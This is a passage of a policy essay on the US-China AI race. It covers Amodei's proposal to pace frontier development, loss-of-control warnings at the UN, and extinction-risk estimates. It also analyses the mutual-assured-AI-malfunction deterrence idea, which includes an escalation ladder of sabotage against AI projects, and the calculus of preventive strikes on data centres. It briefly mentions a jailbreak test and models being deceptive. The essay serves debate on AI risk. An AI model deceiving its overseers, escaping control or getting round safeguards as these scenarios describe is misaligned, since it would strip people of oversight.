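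Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit on its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

### The briefing at the United Nations

On 23 September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

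Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay but stressed cooperation more. He told the Council that the most important decisions should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and that competing countries have come together before when faced with a powerful new technology. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes no specific measure from him. Amodei asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common testing standards. China and the United States could agree to all of these without giving up their places in the race, so they are easier to achieve than a slowdown but would also do less to curb the race.

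Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause it or constrain it with new global governance. China, the rival in the company heads' warnings, called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). That call proves little about China's intentions, because rules that slow down the leader help whoever is behind.

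### Karp and the case for building weapons first

Alex Karp, the head of the defence contractor Palantir, also wants democracies to stay ahead, but mainly because he fears an enemy with better weapons. He therefore has no reason to use a lead to slow down. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Karp wrote that America's adversaries would not pause to debate whether military AI was a good idea. He and Nicholas Zamiska extended the argument in *The Technological Republic* (2025), calling on software engineers to work on national defence. Karp still takes loss of control seriously enough to want limits on how AI can connect itself to power grids and defence networks.

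Karp is right that a democracy cannot protect itself by refusing to build weapons that its enemies will build anyway. The comparison with the atomic bomb helps his case less, because the United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from building one or give the United States lasting dominance. Karp's company, Palantir, also sells the software he thinks democracies need.

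### What does a 10% chance of extinction rest on?

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the main phase of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger's reply, which gave an estimate of more than 10%, supports the claim about what insiders believe.

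Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, as an engineer might calculate a sensor's false alarm rate. To estimate it, Hubinger has to judge how fast AI will improve, whether today's methods of control will still work on much stronger systems, and how much harm an uncontrolled system could do. Small failures in tests are evidence about some of these questions, but they don't determine a probability.

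Other people who have thought hard about the question give very different figures. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Those figures predate the recent advances and should probably be higher now. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they can predict this one. Hubinger knows far more about current models, including unreleased ones, but people who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than average to begin with.

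None of these figures is a measurement, but even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss would be about 30 million lives.

### Leading in order to be safe

Amodei's basic argument is that advanced AI may escape control, that China will build it whatever the United States does, and that it is safer for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. He therefore concludes that American companies must stay ahead and use their lead to develop AI carefully.

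Amodei's argument works only if AI is dangerous in careless hands and manageable in careful ones. If nobody can control advanced AI, an American lead just determines whose AI escapes, and if control is easy, there is little need to slow down. Amodei believes both parts of this condition hold, and wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, is much less confident. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the Council the companies admit catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions".

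Amodei's passage on China covers two consistent possibilities. Chinese developers might lose control of AI, or they might keep control and China could use it for conquest. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei contradicts himself by treating AI as something that might escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. The passage allows for both outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to the United States. A Chinese official could fear that Americans would lose control of their AI, and also fear what the United States could do with an AI that obeyed it.

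Chinese companies are trying to build better models, and some of the people doing so describe the same pressure to continue as their American counterparts. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu carries on because other companies' models would improve even if he slowed his own down. He also especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Each side therefore expects the other to race partly because the other is already racing.

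Bengio told the Council that the race is "not a law of nature" and that companies could slow down if they chose. Any one company could, but that doesn't address Amodei's worry about what would happen if only the American companies did. Nobody has made China a serious offer to stop, so the evidence that it is racing now is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

### How long is the lead, and what could it buy?

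The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Companies on both sides have unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter. It could also close overnight if someone stole an American company's model, which is why Amodei wants better security.

Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country could have better models while the other had better robots, more factories or wider use of AI. The answer differs for Amodei's two fears. American companies need better models to keep careless developers from building an uncontrollable system first. Avoiding defeat by Chinese drones also requires minerals, factories and trained soldiers, which a few months' lead in models would not supply.

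Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but would let American companies slow down only by the length of their lead over China. If Epoch's average of seven months for the lead in models is about right, they could gain at most seven months, and only by using up the whole lead. The rest of the extra time would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well.

The specific measures would gain less time than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities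 by only two or three days, because research would continue. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that the figures are very uncertain. They come from a model of how AI will speed up AI research, which nobody has been able to check against events. The ranking still seems plausible, because interrupting the use of AI to build AI should matter more than starting one training run late.

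Companies might not use an American lead over China to improve safety, because each decides for itself whether to slow down and may be only weeks ahead of its rivals. A company that used a seven-month American lead to slow down could lose its customers to another American company long before China caught up. That is a good reason for Amodei to want legislation, and a reason to doubt that a lead would produce much caution without it. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but its own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants the law to impose.

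### Is China less careful?

Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control, and that American companies have hardly been "carefully preventing" it. The second objection is strong, because the incidents that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown happened at American companies.

Some evidence supports Amodei on the first point. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But the testers worked for a government competing with China, the models are now old, and the test concerned misuse by people, not AI that escapes control. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group, gave an F for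 safety to both Chinese companies it assessed and a C+ to Anthropic, the highest-rated American company. No company it assessed in either country received more than a D for its plans to keep superintelligence (in the narrow sense) under control.

American companies were probably more careful on average than Chinese ones in 2025, at least about misuse and about publishing what they do. But the argument that a careful developer should lead the race requires that developer to be careful enough, not just more careful than its rivals. It isn't obvious that a company graded C+ overall and D in the relevant category meets that standard.

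### Lead, stop together, or carry on

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead.

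A hypothetical example shows where this differs from Amodei's plan. Suppose a careless developer that built superintelligence would have a 30% chance of losing control of it. If the United States keeps its lead, the careless developer has a 20% chance of building it first. If the United States pauses and the talks fail, the lost time raises that chance to 40%. A deal that held would cut the total risk of losing control to 1%. The remaining unknown is the careful developer's chance of losing control.

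| Careful developer's risk | Total risk if the US keeps its lead | Total risk if the US pauses and talks fail | Chance of a deal needed to justify pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 12.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| 25% | 26% | 27% | 4% |

In the middle row, for example, keeping the lead gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Someone who trusts careful developers almost completely would want a 50% chance of a deal before pausing, while someone who thinks they would fail a quarter of the time should pause for a 4% chance of a deal. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about China but disagree about pausing, because they have different views on how hard it is to make AI safe.

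The example leaves out the benefits lost through delay and the risk of war. It also treats leading and negotiating as alternatives, while Amodei wants both. He accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation, but meanwhile wants to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, finds that combination hostile. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026).

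Restrictions do not rule out agreements. The United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet the two superpowers signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. They did so after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to give up its weapons once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and built its own. If the leading country offers to negotiate, its rival may prefer to catch up first.

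People who think the danger is overstated see no reason for either plan. Leavy (2026) objects in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies to share in AI's benefits. If the chance of losing control were one in 10,000 no matter who built the AI, delay would be hard to justify. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI can speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, many people would die because of a five-month delay. Those deaths count against a slowdown, but the chance of AI killing everyone would outweigh them unless it were very small.

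### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he described its strategy as "based on fear-mongering". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan's "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

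One way to test the charge of regulatory capture is to ask which companies each measure would burden most. A waiting period most burdens the company with the best new model, which may well be Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, recounts that Amodei also opposes letting compliance with AI law shield companies from lawsuits, and wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for the opposite. Audits and risk assessments fit the charge better, since a rich company can afford them more easily than a new one.

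The measures against China fit a commercial motive best. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Restricting chips and distillation would weaken those competitors, whether or not it improved safety. Another Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, argues that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business when its product is said to decide the future of civilisation. That status can bring government protection but also government demands, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

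Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but does not want Amodei to set the pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November Amodei partly met this objection by asking for compulsory testing and for government power to block a model. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after that announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect a 14-day wait to cost the company much.

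### Does talk of extinction distract from war?

Shultz's criticism of Amodei resembles Biddle's complaint that fear of rogue machines has drawn attention away from the ship incident. Shultz argues that Amodei warns China might one day use AI to dominate others militarily, while Anthropic supports the American armed forces, which are using AI in a war now.

None of Amodei's five principles is specifically about military use. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic might find that a model was deceptive or easy to misuse, but would not see how an analyst at Special Operations Command used it. To that extent, Biddle is right that a government could adopt the whole plan without addressing the cause of the ship incident.

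It is less clear that worry about catastrophe crowds out worry about present harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not cover military AI, and legislatures have limited time, so they may have to choose between issues even if survey participants can worry about both. Still, the week of the Security Council briefing gives some support to the same conclusion. The day before the briefing, the UN secretary-general had warned about "killer robots", and Borenstein and Peltz write that a key question for most of the leaders present was whether humans or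 machines should control life-and-death decisions.

### Racing while warning

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

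Amodei answers with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff and customers, and its competitors copy it to keep up. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, so getting other companies to match them is not worth the extra speed. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

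There are some signs that the example works. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators on 12 September, and later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies later agreed to carry out, recommended similar steps. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was the cause. Admitting evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than a delay, and nobody has yet shown that competitors will copy a practice that makes them lose their place in the race. Anthropic's 14-day wait will be a better test, especially if a competitor releases a stronger model during it.

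## Could a race to superintelligence provoke an attack?

Amodei wants an American lead in AI because it would allow more time for safety research, but that lead could also frighten China into attacking the companies that hold it. Suppose that in 2028 Chinese spies report that an American company has handed all its research over to AI, and that its models now improve as much in a month as they used to in a year. Officials in Beijing might conclude that the United States will soon have superintelligence (in the narrow sense), and with it the means to find China's submarines, disable its missiles and win any war. Or they might conclude that the Americans are about to lose control of the system, which would be no better for China. In either case, waiting seems more dangerous to them than attacking. They destroy the company's data centres, and the American president has to decide whether the country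 is at war.

Either country could just as easily be the attacker. The attacker would act on beliefs about a technology that nobody has built yet, and a few widely read documents have done a lot to shape those beliefs.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by a former OpenAI researcher, is probably the most influential of them. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. The argument extrapolates from growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, each of which was rising about threefold a year. Together that makes about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a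 clever secondary-school pupil.

Superintelligence would follow, and the first country to have it would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage", a phrase Lawfare quotes. Lawfare also notes that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis. Aschenbrenner foresaw that a rival might attack and, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, wanted nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres. That would work only if Beijing believed that a US president would start a nuclear war over a data centre.

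In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The comparison is less encouraging than the commission probably intended. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would get there first, but the German programme turned out to be far behind. The Manhattan Project was also secret, whereas the commission was openly recommending a race with China.

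AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents the race as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with several colleagues, drawing on trends, war games and expert advice. According to the summary in *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, once AI agents start doing AI research, they go from human-level programming to superhuman intelligence in roughly nine months, and superintelligence arrives by December 2027. In the story, China steals a leading American model, Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, and American officials make contingency plans to bomb Chinese data centres but never carry them out.

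The AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the events predicted for December 2027 would happen in about spring 2029. The forecasters at FutureSearch had thought the original timeline too fast. Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, moved closer to that view during 2025, then shifted their forecasts earlier again in early 2026.

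It is still unclear whether Aschenbrenner's date will prove right. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, found AI good at programming but noted that nobody had shown it doing research on its own from start to finish. That gap has since narrowed, as AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Aschenbrenner also expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and none exists so far. Trump compared the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to science.

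The technical forecasts were somewhat early but reasonable. The claim that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest matters most for a preventive attack, and it remains untested.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* partly in answer to the Manhattan Project proposal. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They argue that a crash programme would work only if China did not interfere. But China would almost certainly notice the programme, because the data centres would be enormous and give off a great deal of heat, and it would then have strong reason to interfere.

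They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none should try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because both have a second-strike capability. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

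1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the chips or the model itself, so that it turns out badly and its developers do not know why. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is the precedent.
3. Hackers openly attack the power stations or cooling systems that a data centre needs.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre physically. The three men think this would probably be unnecessary.
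5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) deny that they are advocating an attack. They argue that MAIM already exists, because data centres are easy to hit and AI companies' security is poor, and that governments should make it safer. They want each side to explain in advance what would make it escalate, and companies to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They also suggest that inspections could eventually replace some of the spying.

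Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the argument as a forecast that great powers will use force to stop one another. This reading is useful because the forecast could be right even if the policy were bad. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that many critics of MAIM are really objecting to the race. If two countries are racing towards something that could end the loser's independence, sabotage is likely even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

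### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Deterrence between AI rivals resembles nuclear deterrence in one important respect, because both depend on each side staying vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Their advice will be hard to explain to a company that has just spent tens of billions of dollars on a data centre. It also conflicts with the tighter security that Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want, though a company could presumably guard its models against thieves without putting its buildings underground.

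The main difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so nobody fires anything when it works. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it has hurt anyone, and may need actual attacks to keep working. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and think it unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Later events have weakened that comparison. Five months after they published it, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds.

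AI projects are also hard to observe. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos. They can also find a data centre, but cannot see whether its computers are designing drugs or training a superintelligence, and a better algorithm might leave no outward trace. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this problem is bigger than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. A government could miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but mistakes in the evidence do more harm under a policy of attacking when the evidence looks bad enough.

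A government would also have to know when to act. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, the "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. But companies are approaching this line gradually, and an outsider could hardly tell a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research from one where it does all of it. Abecassis fears that the last stage could take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years.

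They also defend vagueness, writing that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that no rival has tested the threshold. But a cyberattack that causes a blackout is obvious to everyone. That threat leaves unclear the response, or at most the size of the attack that would trigger it, whereas with superintelligence two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened at all.

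The effects of even successful sabotage may not last. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fit on ordinary storage devices, so a company that lost one data centre could carry on from a copy in another. Destroying the factories that make the chips would do more lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They want MAIM to keep things stable only for some years, until something better replaces it, which is a modest aim and more plausible than permanent prevention.

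In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make what seems to be the best objection to the idea that the threat of sabotage would deter a country. The country loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rising pressure would force the racing country to spend heavily on protection, steer it towards less dangerous methods, and prove its intentions to everyone else. This could slow a determined country down, but to make it stop, the attacker would probably have to threaten something besides the project. That means starting nearer the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

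Some critics doubt that the motive to attack exists. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, are sceptical of MAIM partly because China and the United States are only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could make a gap of months impossible to close. Nobody can settle this at present, but the possibility could be enough to worry China's leaders.

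### When would an attack look worthwhile?

A simple calculation helps to separate these disagreements. A preventive attack pays, in expectation, if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

where *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *p* is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise bring the feared loss, *L* is the size of that loss, and *C* is the expected cost of retaliation. The numbers below are invented, and *C* is 10 throughout.

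| What the attacker believes | *s* | *p* | *L* | Expected gain | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival may gain a temporary lead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | No |
| The rival may gain lasting dominance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | Yes |
| The same, but the rival can rebuild elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | No |
| The rival can rebuild, and dominance is almost certain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | No |
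| The rival can rebuild, and its AI may kill everyone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30 | Yes |

The attacker is more worried in the second row than in the first, although nobody's computers or missiles have changed. Persuading a government that superintelligence is two years away raises *p*, and saying that the nation's survival depends on it raises *L*. Either claim may be true, and a person who believes it has good reason to say so. But together they can make an attack look sensible to a leader who would have dismissed it a year earlier.

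When the rival can easily rebuild, being surer of the danger is not enough. Even at *p* = 1, the expected gain would be only 10. Talk of extinction has a different effect because *L* has no obvious limit, and a large enough *L* outweighs everything else in the formula.

The calculation should also include the catastrophe that the attack itself could cause. Suppose that *r* is the chance that attacking leads to nuclear war, that the war would be as bad as the loss the attacker fears, and that attacking has no other downside that matters. Then *C* is *r* × *L*, the two *L*s cancel, and the attack is worthwhile only if *s* × *p* is greater than *r*. With the numbers in the second row, the risk of nuclear war would have to be below 15%. If the rival can rebuild, as in the third row, it would have to be below 3%. A leader thinking of bombing a nuclear power's most valuable industry could not be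 confident that the risk was below either threshold.

Someone who thinks that uncontrolled AI would kill everybody, while many people would survive a nuclear war, could conclude that an attack is worth the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, proposed an international ban in 2023 and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That position follows fairly directly from his belief that extinction is close to certain, but much less easily from an estimate of a few per cent.

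The formula also compares attacking only with doing nothing. In the second row, the attack has an expected benefit of 15 and a downside of 10, for a net gain of 5. Suppose talks had a downside of 1 and a one in four chance of stopping the project. Their net gain would be 0.25 × 0.3 × 100 − 1, or 6.5. A government could be very frightened, believe that an attack would leave it better off, and still do better by negotiating first. Talks are also more promising if the fear is of losing control of the system, since the country building it has just as much to lose.

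American officials faced a real decision of this kind in the early 1960s, when the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities as it neared its first nuclear test. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that China could rebuild what it lost. In the formula's terms, *L* and *s* were both too low. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Fears of a nuclear-armed China were reasonable, but nothing that followed suggests that a preventive war would have been the better choice.

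### How likely is it?

In a 2025 RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identify what pushes states towards preventive war and apply these factors to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

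This second result should worry Americans who assume that the danger comes only from a desperate China, because the attacker in this case would be the leading country, quite possibly the United States. That country could plausibly decide to attack after building AGI. Until then, *p* is a guess, but the first country to build AGI would have a much better idea of what a rival could do with the same technology. It might also expect its own AI to make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less likely to hurt.

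Uncertainty about what AGI will do may increase the pressure on leaders to act early, but it may also discourage them from taking great risks over a vague and distant danger, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study summary reprinted by an Argentine defence university. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

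Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the RAND study in the newsletter Import AI that experts who explain powerful AI to governments may be making war more likely, because the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe in it. Clark recognises that most people would still want leaders to be informed. They are probably right, because officials who found out only during a crisis would have the least time to consider alternatives to an attack.

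In August the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes wants the US government to examine what it could do if China seemed about to reach AGI first. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before the system was finished. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. However, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the paper sound like a recommendation to attack.

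William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thought that bombing data centres over their possible future use would be reckless. Planning for emergencies is a normal part of defence work, and refusing to think about a strike would not make one less likely. But publishing a plan for a strike gives Chinese officials a new reason to hide, disperse and hurry China's AI projects, which would make them harder to monitor and probably less safe.

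Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already fighting the United States, and neither facility was in the United States. An attack on AI might likewise be most likely during a war that had begun over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a government already close to fighting over the island might also see a chance to cripple its rival's AI.

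### A trap for both sides

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have good reason to attack first, they argue, and the United States could escape that risk in only three ways. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to beat it. The United States might keep its project secret, but even the original Manhattan Project leaked to Soviet spies. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

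The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal its research, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman add that AI progress fast enough to leave every other military behind would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts and Congress.

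The argument is strong against the race that Aschenbrenner described, but its three ways out omit a possibility. China might understand the danger, expect to lose, and still hold back because the United States has thousands of nuclear warheads. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited attack might seem containable. That is possible, but attacking would be an extraordinary gamble. They also acknowledge that most American politicians want a general technological advantage over China, which is a different goal from winning a race to superintelligence. Their argument has little force against politicians who only want better software and more chips.

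Their other main claim concerns game theory. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 to each side and a race between both a value of 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The table in the paper, read in the usual order, has those last two the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

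If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so on these numbers even quite weak inspections would be enough.

But the result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 given to winning alone. A leader who valued it at 9 would need to be 50% sure that the rival would hold back before doing the same, and one who valued it above 10 would race regardless. People who want to race generally think that winning would be very good. Calling the race a "trust dilemma" does not show otherwise, so Katzke and Futerman have to convince them that it would not be, because of war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

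Other recent models support similar conclusions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. This agreement is encouraging but weaker than it may seem, because each model assumes that leaders recognise the shared risk and care enough about it.

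Hendrycks and Khoja also want cooperation, but they doubt that wary governments would accept a halt without some way to stop cheating. They see the threat of sabotage as the way to achieve cooperation. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war could be enough to enforce a halt once leaders understood the danger. Both proposals require each government to know roughly what the other is building, so better inspection would be useful whichever pair is right.

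Michael Mazarr, a co-author of the RAND commentary on MAIM, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the great powers rely on restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough, whoever reaches AGI first, by developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons and making its own AI industry harder to disrupt.

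Resilience lowers *L* in the earlier calculation. If a country could recover from most of what a rival's AI might do to it, so that *L* fell from 100 to 30, the expected gain from an attack in the second row would drop from 15 to 4.5, far too little to justify attacking. Resilience requires neither a treaty nor trust between the two sides. It would help much less if superintelligence arrived as suddenly as Aschenbrenner expects, or if the danger were a system that nobody could control, because a country cannot recover from an event that kills everyone in it.

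## How do Chinese officials describe the same dangers?

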